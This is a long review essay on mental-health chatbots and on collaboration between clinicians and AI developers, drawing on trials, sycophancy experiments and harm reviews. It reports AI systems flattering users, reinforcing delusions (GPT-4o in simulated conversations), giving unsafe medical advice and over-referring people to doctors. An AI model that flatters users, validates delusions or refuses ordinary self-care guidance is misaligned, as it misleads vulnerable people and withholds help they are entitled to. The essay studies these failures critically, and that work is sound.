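The fall from 15% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 4% and 2% is only about eight responses and could be chance. The judge came from the same company as the models, and Anthropic gives no figure for how closely the judge agreed with clinicians. The most common defence was intellectualisation, or using thought to avoid an uncomfortable feeling. A judge can recognise an analytical reply to an emotional message, but calling that reply a defence assumes that the model had a feeling to avoid.

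The same system card includes findings from Eleos, an organisation that studies AI welfare. Eleos interviewed two versions of the model 259 times and ran automated tests. The model was largely consistent in saying which tasks it preferred. But its stated preferences only weakly predicted which harmless tasks it chose. For example, it tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Although the psychiatrist had expected the model to judge its own behaviour accurately, Eleos's results suggest that it did not do so when stating its task preferences.

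### Should anyone call a model neurotic?

There is a reasonable case for borrowing human terms. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's written values for its model, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts, having learned from human text, and thinks some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues add that models sometimes take on human roles, including in mental health care. Clinical terms can also save explanation. A psychiatrist who says "compulsive compliance" gives a colleague a good idea of what to look for in the next conversation.

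Jung and colleagues object that giving models human questionnaires encourages people to think of the models as human, and that a reassuring score can hide harmful behaviour. Therapy-style interviews carry a similar risk. In *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, Dolan (2026) reports on a study that treated chatbots as therapy clients. The chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood, their safety training as punishment by parents, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as betrayal.

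Models are trained on many memoirs and case histories in which a client tells a therapist about a painful childhood, so a model could tell a similar story about its training whether or not it felt any distress. A psychologist could learn more by having a careers adviser ask the same model the same questions. If the model then described its training as a happy apprenticeship, the first story would look like a response to the setting.

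A similar approach could show which clinical terms are worth keeping. "Compulsive compliance" implies that a model will give in when a user keeps repeating a false claim. Researchers already count how often this happens in tests of sycophancy, but counting replies can't show whether the model is under the inner pressure that "compulsive" also implies.

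## Are users better off?

To find out whether people are better off for using a model, researchers have to compare them with similar people who used something else or nothing, because rubrics, simulated users and questionnaires all measure the model rather than the people. Several such comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a few weeks with a chatbot can slightly reduce symptoms of depression, that flattering answers can distort how people see their own quarrels, and that any average effect on loneliness has so far been too small to detect. None of these studies shows how much of any benefit came from clinicians' or psychologists' advice.

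### A good answer that never reaches the patient

The clearest warning against trusting test scores comes from general medicine. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), they first gave the scenarios to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%.

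Then 1,298 people in Britain worked on the scenarios. Some used one of the three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. People using a model identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group did.

The researchers read roughly 30 of the conversations closely. People often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two people described the same bleed in the brain. One reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how suddenly the headache started.

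The participants were acting out an illness, and someone who really had the symptoms might describe them better, or much worse. The models are also old, but newer ones may not solve the problem, because the old models' advice on what to do was mediocre even when they were tested without users. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports on a study of later models, including GPT-5, which researchers also tested without users. Almost all tended to recommend seeing a doctor more often than necessary. In each of 13 cases that people could safely have treated at home, at least one model gave the wrong advice at least once.

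Bean and colleagues concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict what goes wrong with real users, according to the news release in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. This matters for mental health too, because the largest tests there rely on simulated users, which may give details a real person would leave out.

### Loneliness and reliance

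Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI together ran the best-known trial of how chatbots affect people's social lives. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three modes (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal and non-personal), and measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

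Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation made a significant difference to any of these. Fang and colleagues reported some early advantages for voice in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, so older accounts of the trial can be out of date. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version of it they had.

The lack of a significant difference does not mean that chatbots have no effect. Researchers often express a difference between two groups as *d*, which is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference if each group has about 16/d² people. If Fang and colleagues divided people equally, each mode had about 327, so the smallest difference they could reliably detect was:

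d = √(16 / 327) ≈ 0.22

The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also could not have detected an effect shared by all the chatbot versions, because every participant used a chatbot.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 participants to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

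The finding about heavy users is hard to interpret because talking to a chatbot for hours might make people lonelier, but people who are already lonely might also be more likely to do it. Following people over time helps to separate these explanations, and so far the results conflict. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) includes one such study, which found that poor mental health predicted later problematic use, but problematic use did not predict later poor mental health. Metko, in a newsletter on brain research, mentions another in which people who sought social support from chatbots became lonelier afterwards. Both effects could occur, in different people or in the same people at different times.

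A chatbot may also help users less than the alternative would. 404 Media reports on an experiment with new university students, who are often lonely. Texting with a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on their loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. A company that only asked the students how they felt straight after each chat might have missed this, because chatbots tend to lift people's mood in the moment.

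### What flattery does to judgement

Experiments on sycophancy address alignment more directly, because researchers can make one version of a chatbot more agreeable while keeping everything else about it the same. Computer scientists and psychologists have collaborated on several of these experiments.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, described in more detail in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with the other participants, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as 9%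 better.

The researchers made their sycophantic chatbot about as agreeable as commercial ones, rather than exaggerating its flattery. The experiment measured what people said they would do about the conflict, not whether they later apologised. In an earlier experiment with written scenarios, the non-sycophantic chatbot sided with the online community that had judged the user to be in the wrong. A difference between the two groups may therefore mean that flattery made one more self-righteous, or that criticism made the other more humble.

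Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The measures differed from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that criticism from their comparison chatbot may explain part of the effect they found.

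Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day or had no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so the finding needs replication before companies rely on it. Because it compares two chatbots, it also does not show that chatbot use in itself lowered satisfaction.

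The strongest evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which two economists gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, some people discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it, and others decided without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected people to move further apart.

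Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the facts and counterarguments in the conversation and discounted the flattery. On questions with a correct answer, people became slightly more accurate. When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, it brought people's views together less but did not push them further apart.

| Experiment | What the sycophantic chatbot was compared with | Main result |
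|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that did not take the user's side | Users felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | Slightly lower satisfaction with real-world social contact |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | People with opposite leanings ended up closer together |

These results can all be true. A sycophantic adviser may be better than no adviser but worse than an honest one. If so, companies have good reason to reduce sycophancy, but users do not necessarily have good reason to stop asking it for advice. The subject probably matters as well, because people have less pride at stake in an investment than in a family quarrel, and a chatbot has more information about investing than about the user's family.

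It can also matter whether the chatbot provides new information. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people had to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's ordinary replies made them more confident in their guesses but no closer to finding the rule. Someone who suspects that the neighbours are sending signals through a radiator is in a similar position, because the chatbot has no facts about the neighbours. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments involved people with delusions.

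The studies also differ on how much flattery people want. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may like about as much flattery as they already get. If so, training on their preferences would leave models about as sycophantic as they are now.

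### Do chatbots relieve symptoms?

Some joint projects aim to treat people rather than to avoid harming them. At the University of Washington, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues worked with the charity Mental Health America on a tool that helps people reframe negative thoughts. Someone who writes "I'll never make friends here" gets help seeing the situation in a more balanced way. For a first study, published in 2023, mental health practitioners wrote example reframings. The team found that people preferred specific or empathetic reframings to relentlessly positive ones.

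In a field study published in 2024, 15,531 visitors to the charity's website used a version of the tool. It made the emotion less intense for 67% of them, and 65% said it helped them overcome the thought. Adolescents benefited less, but simpler language improved their results. However, people gave ratings only before and after a single session, so the study cannot show whether they still felt better a week later, or whether just writing the thought down would have helped as much.

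Researchers and clinicians at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a therapy chatbot. *The Digital Mirror* describes a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues of 210 people with problems such as depression and anxiety. One group used Therabot for a month while the other waited for access. Symptoms fell more among those who used it. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score because the researchers assigned people at random and measured their symptoms.

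The Therabot trial's results have two other possible explanations. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while people with a new treatment expect to improve, and either belief can affect how they answer a questionnaire. Staff also checked Therabot's messages after it sent them and contacted participants when something was wrong, so the trial tested a chatbot with clinical supervision, which few users of a commercial app would have.

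Earlier trials were also encouraging. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first trial of the scripted chatbot Woebot, depression fell more among students who used it for two weeks than among students who only received information (*d* of about 0.44). But results from scripted programs may not apply to language models, and *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* notes that most of the chatbots in earlier reviews used ready-made responses.

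In April 2026, Kuta, Novak and colleagues published *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial testing whether a language model needs a therapeutic design at all. They divided 147 adults into three groups. The first used ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused therapy by helping the user identify a problem and find a small step towards solving it. The second talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third had no chatbot. The first two groups were meant to have nine sessions over three weeks.

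Scores on a standard depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. Both differences were statistically significant, but smaller than the change of about 3.3 points that researchers usually consider noticeable to a patient. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or how far depression interfered with daily life.

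The difference between the two chatbots was only 0.19 points, in ChatMind's favour. This doesn't show that they work equally well, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.59 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.20 in favour of ChatGPT. Either could be better by nearly as much as both seemed to help. Only 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey. Many participants came through another app from ChatMind's parent company, and everyone knew which group they were in.

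The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, a model that reinforced delusions or mania in most of Transluce's simulated conversations. This is consistent with the trial's result, because Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and a trial of 60 people using ChatGPT would be very unlikely to include someone in the early stages of psychosis. A chatbot can help most users a little and still be dangerous to a few, and an average over a small, healthy sample will reflect only the help.

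### A long list of harms, with few rates

Studies of benefit are poorly suited to detecting rare harm, so it makes sense to compare them with research that looked for harm directly. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how language-model chatbots could damage mental health.

The review lists 22 kinds of harm, from encouraging suicidal thoughts to the distress of losing a chatbot when a company shuts it down. The list comes from 32 of the papers, which discuss possible harms without measuring them, so it shows what researchers worry about, not how often these harms happen. Nine of those papers warn about people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts or psychosis. Only one mentions that a chatbot could encourage users to see themselves as patients.

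| Subject | Papers | What the evidence mostly consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Models' answers to written cases, and users' experiences |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations and a few experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations, interviews and posts in online forums |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical papers and one test with simulated users |

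Of the harms Diel and colleagues examined, the best supported is that people who hand mental work such as essay writing to a chatbot tend to do worse at it themselves, which has little to do with therapy. For emotional dependence, 19 of the 36 papers report correlations, which cannot show whether the chatbot use or the user's difficulties came first. Many of the questionnaires also borrow their questions from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinicians' assessments. One survey found mild to moderate "problematic use" in more than 76% of regular users, a rate so high that the questionnaire may be counting a lot of ordinary enthusiasm as problematic.

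Most studies of harmful advice report only what the model wrote, not how users responded to it. Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms, and the experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim measured attitudes and satisfaction rather than symptoms.

The review cannot show that chatbots do more harm than good, because it deliberately left out papers about benefits. It also gives no rates of harm, but this does not mean the harms are rare. Randomised trials would give the best evidence of cause, but nobody can ethically assign people to a chatbot to see whether it makes them psychotic. The searches ended in November 2025, so the review does not include the Vanderbilt study of patient records. That study gives some idea of how often clinicians record AI-related delusions, but it does not cover people who never saw a clinician.

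### Did the collaboration make the difference?

Improvement among Therabot's users does not by itself show that the clinicians who helped build it made it more effective. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, people also improved with a general-purpose chatbot, and some of the improvement in both trials may have come from having any attentive partner to write to. Comparing the two trials' results would not isolate the clinicians' contribution either, because the trials used different participants, measures and control groups.

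Improvements between generations of models are also hard to attribute to clinicians, because clinical advice is only one of many things that change. Even if clinicians caused the whole improvement in test scores, the Oxford study shows that people using a model may benefit little from its ability.

The trial by Kuta and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, but it compared two products rather than two ways of developing a chatbot. ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in their structure, apps and how easy they were to start using. The paper describes ChatMind's therapeutic approach but not what clinicians did in its development. Omissions like this are common. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, found that only 6 of 20 studies of therapeutic chatbots explicitly adopted a psychological theory. Unless researchers report who designed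 a chatbot and on what basis, nobody can pool their trials to see whether clinical involvement was associated with better results.

A better comparison would change only one thing. Woebot's makers ran a trial like this to answer a different question. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, 160 people spent two weeks using either the usual scripted Woebot or a version of the same product with generative AI added. The trial was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the researchers dealing with them knew who had which version.

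To test collaboration in the same way, a company could have two kinds of team prepare copies of the same model for conversations about mental health. One would consist only of engineers, who could use published guidelines, textbooks and advice from other models. The other would also include clinicians and research psychologists. Both would get the same budget and number of weeks, since otherwise a better result might be due only to extra work. Giving the engineers access to textbooks also makes the test fair to people who think models already contain the clinical knowledge they need.

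Comparing one team that includes clinicians with one that doesn't would not be enough, however many users took part, because the first team's version might do better only because of one gifted psychiatrist, or one careless engineer on the other team. Several teams of each kind would have to build their versions independently, and the analysis would have to treat teams as well as users as the sample. A third kind of team, with people who have lived through mental illness in place of clinicians, could show whether the benefit comes from professional training or from having anyone on the team who understands the problem.

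Users would then agree to take part and receive a version at random, without knowing who had made it. Researchers from outside the company would measure symptoms, daily functioning, contact with friends and whether people sought help when they needed it, at the start and several months later. They would publish in advance which outcome mattered most. Some participants would have no chatbot, because comparing the versions only with each other could not show whether they all left people worse off.

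The difference between two competent versions would probably be small. With a *d* of 0.1, the rule of thumb gives 16/0.1², or 1,600 people per version, before allowing for differences between teams. If only 63% finished, as in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, researchers would need to recruit about 2,500 for each, which would make the trial large but not unusual.

Rare harms need far more people. Suppose that a serious crisis involving the chatbot occurs in 1 in 10,000 users of one version and half as many users of the other. The number needed in each group is roughly:

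8 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / (0.0001 − 0.00005)² = 480,000

Only a company with a very large number of users could run such a comparison. Companies rarely release an update to everyone on the same day, so they could choose at random who gets it first, invite both groups to answer the same questions over the following weeks, and have independent researchers compare the groups before everyone else receives it. They would not have to withhold a change they already believed to be safer. A few weeks would be too short to study slow changes such as withdrawal from friends, but long enough to see whether the update made people in distress more likely to contact someone who could help.

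## What gets in the way, and what helps?

Trials comparing teams with and without clinicians would need several professions to cooperate closely, which they have seldom done so far. *An Integrative Survey on Mental Health Conversational Agents* (Cho, Rai and colleagues, 2023) examined 102 papers from 2017 to 2022 that built or tested a mental health chatbot. Judging by the authors' affiliations, only 20 were interdisciplinary. These were 11 of the 43 papers from a medical database and 9 of the 59 from computing databases.

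Affiliations are a rough guide to collaboration, since they may miss a psychologist employed by a computing department but include a psychiatrist who read one draft. The papers also predate the wide use of language models. More recently, *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,006 of 3,962 papers on language models at leading AI venues, about a quarter, cited at least one psychology publication, though a single citation is weak evidence of collaboration.

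These studies show that the fields are far apart, but not why. The evidence on causes comes mostly from interviews and the opinions of people who have worked in mixed teams.

### One word, several meanings

A clinician might write in a behaviour policy that the model should "validate" distressed users. To a therapist, this means acknowledging that a feeling makes sense, such as the fear of a man who hears signals in his radiator. But in everyday English, validating a belief means confirming it, so an engineer might reward replies that agree that the signals are real.

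Engineers use "validation" to mean checking a model on data held back from training, while research psychologists use it to mean gathering evidence that a test measures what it should. If an engineer reports a "validated" empathy score, a psychologist may wrongly assume that someone has compared it with human judgements.

The word "safety" causes similar confusion. To many AI researchers, it includes stopping a model from helping to make weapons or escaping human control. A clinician is more likely to ask whether a particular patient is in immediate danger. A company can truthfully report progress on the first kind of safety to someone who is asking about the second.

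McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and named the difficulty of translating ideas between fields as the main barrier to interdisciplinary work. They note that scholars in the humanities may recognise a moral hazard but struggle to describe it in a form engineers can use. However, the search covered only papers classed as computer science, up to November 2023, and one person coded them, so the conclusion mostly reflects a computing perspective. Nobody measured how much time or quality is lost in this translation.

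The same review found that papers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may prefer reassurance tonight, have the goal of driving without checking for accidents, and value independence. A developer who treats these as the same will probably train on the preference, because it is the easiest to collect.

Shared definitions help, but people also need to agree on what kind of product they are defining. In interviews for *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026), technologists and clinicians at first showed little agreement about what responsible design meant. The paper's title compares such AI to primary care, a nutritional supplement and a yoga instructor. People expect a supplement to be harmless and honestly labelled, but they don't expect it to notice that they are ill. A team can argue about "safety"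 for months if it hasn't chosen which of these standards to apply.

Examples often work better than a glossary. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. When the team asked teaching experts to improve the criteria for an automated judge, some lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. They began to understand the judge's role only after seeing sample scores with explanations. One expert suggested changing the wording during the session and seeing how the score changed. Clinicians and engineers could work out what each means by "validate" in an afternoon, by grading the same ten replies separately and discussing the ones they graded differently.

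*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), based on interviews with 21 practitioners at 14 organisations, makes a related case for letting technical details "leak" between designers and engineers instead of hiding them when one group hands work to the other.

People trained in two fields can translate between colleagues every day, but it is risky to depend on a few of them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, which share a subject but not a vocabulary. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The divide may be less stark than this suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. If links between computing and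 psychiatry are as concentrated, a few people changing jobs could break many of them. Someone trained in both fields also can't replace a practising clinician, and may be the only person on the team able to spot a mistake in the translation.

### Trials take years and models last months

Between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model at least twice. A trial with three months of recruitment, six of follow-up and three of analysis would have reported on a model that most people no longer used.

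Careful clinical development can succeed, but it can take fifteen years, and few AI companies would wait that long. *Insights from fifteen years of real-world development, testing and implementation* (Cross, Mangelsdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Orygen Digital, part of an Australian youth mental health centre. Its online therapy platform began with a pilot study of 20 young people recovering from a first episode of psychosis. After further trials and five versions, it is available in more than 400 services.

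Orygen's team also found it hard to fit designing products with young people into agile development, in which programmers release small changes quickly and revise them. They now mix the two approaches. They report this from experience and have not compared it with other ways of working.

A company may replace a model before a trial of it ends. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying things that outlast a model, such as a rule for how to respond when users repeatedly ask for reassurance. If the rule helps users of two successive models, it will probably help users of the next one. Companies could also keep an old model available to approved researchers until a trial ends, unless the model turns out to be dangerous.

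Early involvement saves time too. If clinicians choose the outcomes and questionnaires while engineers are still training the model, a trial can start on the day of release. This doesn't shorten the follow-up period, which might be six months, for example.

### What each field rewards

Cho and colleagues found that 40 of the 43 medical papers measured outcomes in people, such as symptoms or mood. All six papers from the main database for language-processing research measured only dialogue quality. Researchers may be doing what their reviewers reward, or they may be using the methods they know.

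A hospital's ethics committee may take months to approve a study with patients, while computing conferences have fixed deadlines, so a joint team may have to miss the conference or leave out the patients. Cho and colleagues found 24 papers that involved people but did not mention ethical approval, 21 of them from computer science.

*The Cost-Benefit of Interdisciplinarity in AI for Mental Health* (Drakos, Paraschou and colleagues, 2025) lists publishing norms and restricted funding among the barriers to joint work, but cites earlier literature for this and adds no new data. The complaint is plausible. For example, a psychiatrist might spend a year working out what counts as reinforcing a delusion. Reviewers at a computing conference would want tests on many models, editors at a psychiatric journal would want patient data, and a company would want something it could release. The definition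 might do little for the psychiatrist's career even if it were the most useful part of the project.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest offering experts authorship, acknowledgement or a share of the rights. Authorship costs almost nothing and helps an academic, but a nurse who gives up a day at the clinic would probably prefer a day's pay. A team can also publish the definition in a clinical journal and the benchmark at a conference, so that each profession gets credit in a venue it values.

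### Private conversations

Even conversations about teaching can be too private to collect. The team that Szymanski and colleagues observed wanted to record real consultations between lecturers and teaching experts, but gave up the idea because recording might damage trust and discourage lecturers from coming. The team then tried staged conversations with four volunteers, which produced too little material. Finally, the developers built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts produced more than 130 dialogues by typing replies to it.

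That was still too few for training, so the developers used the dialogues as a pattern for 1,000 synthetic ones, which they had no time to check directly before training the chatbot. Each step was a reasonable response to a shortage, but the chatbot learned mostly from dialogues that no expert had written.

Companies with popular chatbots have plenty of real conversations, but outsiders can seldom study them. In one exception, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about use. Researchers' dependence on companies for data isn't new. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions* (Malgaroli, Hull and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 102 studies of conversations between people, such as therapy sessions, and found that digital health platforms were the largest suppliers of data.

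In their 2025 paper on language models, Malgaroli and colleagues propose a global repository of clinical data under an independent non-profit organisation. They also recommend federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's internal numbers to a central computer, which combines them. The records never leave the hospital.

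Sharing only the changes to a model protects patients better than copying their records, although attackers can sometimes recover private details from those changes. This method is better suited to training a model than to studying one, because clinicians can't read the conversations. Hospital records also don't contain what people tell chatbots.

For questions about how often something happens, a company could publish counts with random noise added to hide individuals. In a common form of this method, called differential privacy, a setting written as ε controls the noise. If each person can change a count by at most one, then:

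average error = 1/ε

When ε is 0.1, the average error is 10. This hardly affects a count of 100,000 users, but it makes a count of 12 almost useless. The method therefore works well for common problems in large countries and badly for rare harms in small communities, where clinicians may know least.

Clinicians also can't tell from counts where a conversation went wrong. To find out, a few approved researchers could read conversations on a company's secure computers, or users could donate their own. Donation avoids the problem of consent, but researchers would learn little from it about people who would never donate.

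### Experts as labellers

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers of AI for places with few resources. The developers treated experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, they blamed the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions.

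Those interviews show only how developers saw experts. Psychiatrists advising a wealthy company also have more bargaining power than most farmers. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of machine-learning papers, notes that experts with higher social standing are less vulnerable to exploitation, but that papers often don't even specify what their experts are expert in.

Szymanski and colleagues provide newer evidence, from 12 weeks inside their university team in 2025. Experts there did have a say in the criteria, though only six took part in the workshops, in pairs, for 90 minutes each. They made mostly small edits because they couldn't see how a change would affect the scores. Later, when the experts found rating whole conversations too tedious, the developers took over, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. A team short of time can unintentionally end up excluding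 experts.

Some of the experts also worried about what they were giving away. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", one said of the simulator. They took part largely because they trusted their university, and would have been less comfortable helping a for-profit company.

Developers sometimes have less power than the experts whose knowledge they need. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024) draws on four years of fieldwork in a fashion company, where developers needed knowledge from colleagues over whom they had no authority. A busy consultant psychiatrist can likewise ignore an engineer's emails.

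There seems to be no comparable study of clinicians who advise AI companies, so outsiders have to rely on company announcements and individual opinions. An independent researcher could interview members of OpenAI's physician network, if their contracts allowed it.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend teaching experts how the system works, telling them how the team will use their contributions, and agreeing on limits to reuse. These steps are sensible, but they need to happen before experts contribute, because a company can't easily remove an expert's answers from a model already trained on them. Experts also need a way to change the question. A clinician whose only task is to score a reply for empathy has nowhere to write that the man with the radiator hasn't slept for days and that the model should have asked about his sleep. A comment box would be enough if someone had to answer the comments.

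### Pay, secrecy and access

A clinician who criticises a company may lose a fee, and an evaluator may lose early access to its next model. Both can be aware of this without being threatened. There is little direct evidence of how often this risk affects advice on AI, but research on medicines has found that industry-funded trials tend to reach more favourable conclusions.

Ties to industry are easy to find. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, disclose that one of them consults for digital mental health and AI companies, and that several others run or helped found ventures of their own. They declare no competing financial interests related to the paper. These ties are not evidence of bias, and someone who has never worked with a company may misunderstand how it builds a product. Disclosure lets readers take the ties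 into account, but they still can't see what a confidentiality clause kept out of a paper.

Published access agreements help with this. Transluce has released its own template. Readers of any such agreement should check whether the company can delay publication or change the conclusions, when it can withdraw access, and who keeps the data. A company can reasonably ask for a month to fix a security flaw before the public hears of it, but not for the right to approve the findings.

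Publishing the terms takes little effort, and companies have few good reasons to refuse. But readers can't tell from an agreement whether an evaluator softened a sentence in the hope of being invited back. Guaranteed access for several years would reduce that temptation, because one critical report could not end it, and so would funding from several sources. For advisers, the most useful term would be a right to publish their objections, such as those OpenAI's council raised to the erotic mode.

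### Who answers for the advice?

A therapist who gives harmful advice can often repair some of the damage. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, a therapist writing as epachesky says they would spend "a whole session (or 10!)" fixing a potentially harmful remark. A clinician who helps write a behaviour policy can't repair harm this way, because they never meet the people the policy affects.

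AI companies and therapists also work at different scales. A rule that is right for 99% of users and affects a million conversations a week would be wrong in about 10,000 of them. A therapist with 30 patients and the same error rate would usually be wrong about at most one. But a company can correct a bad rule for everyone in a day, while a profession may take years to change its habits.

Few clinicians are involved in some of these decisions. By epachesky's count, only ten clinicians checked the automated judges in three recent tests of mental health conversations, and one of the tests had none. (Other clinicians may have helped to design the tests.)

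Discussions of responsibility mostly concern patient care. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (2026) says that AI can't be held accountable on its own, so clinicians and organisations must oversee its risks, which adds to clinicians' workload. Malgaroli and colleagues want policy to divide responsibility between the organisations that develop a system and those that deploy it, but leave the details to others. Neither discusses the responsibility of clinicians who advise developers, a subject on which there is little beyond opinion.

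The company should be responsible for the outcome, because it chooses the final wording, sees the results and decides on the release. Clinicians should be responsible only for the quality of their advice. They should refuse questions outside their competence, say when there is little evidence, and object if the company credits them with a rule they opposed.

A dated record of the advice and what the company did with it would make it possible to hold both the advisers and the company accountable for their part. Company lawyers may resist this because the record could become evidence in a lawsuit, which is also why it would be useful.

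### When is a mixed team worth the cost?

Drakos and colleagues argue that experts in technology, healthcare, ethics and law should each help develop a chatbot at the stages where they can contribute most. Technologists would work on it throughout. Clinicians would identify what users need, advise on the design and assess benefits and risks. Ethicists would define the values the chatbot should respect, and lawyers would specify the legal requirements and check that the chatbot met them.

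| Costs that Drakos and colleagues list | Benefits they expect |
|---|---|
| Different terminology and priorities | Fewer overlooked risks to privacy and safety |
| Conflicting timelines and expectations | A chatbot that suits its users' circumstances |
| Little training in one another's fields | Better compliance with the law |
| Funding and publishing rules that favour single disciplines | New directions for research |

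They do not measure any of these and acknowledge that someone still has to. Their evidence is an overview of seven chatbots. One project had no healthcare expert and another had no technologist. Three involved both professions at every stage. The other two also had ethicists, though one involved them only in the design. None of the seven had a lawyer. They chose some of the papers for being interdisciplinary, so the sample can't show how common such teams are. The overview also doesn't compare how well the chatbots worked.

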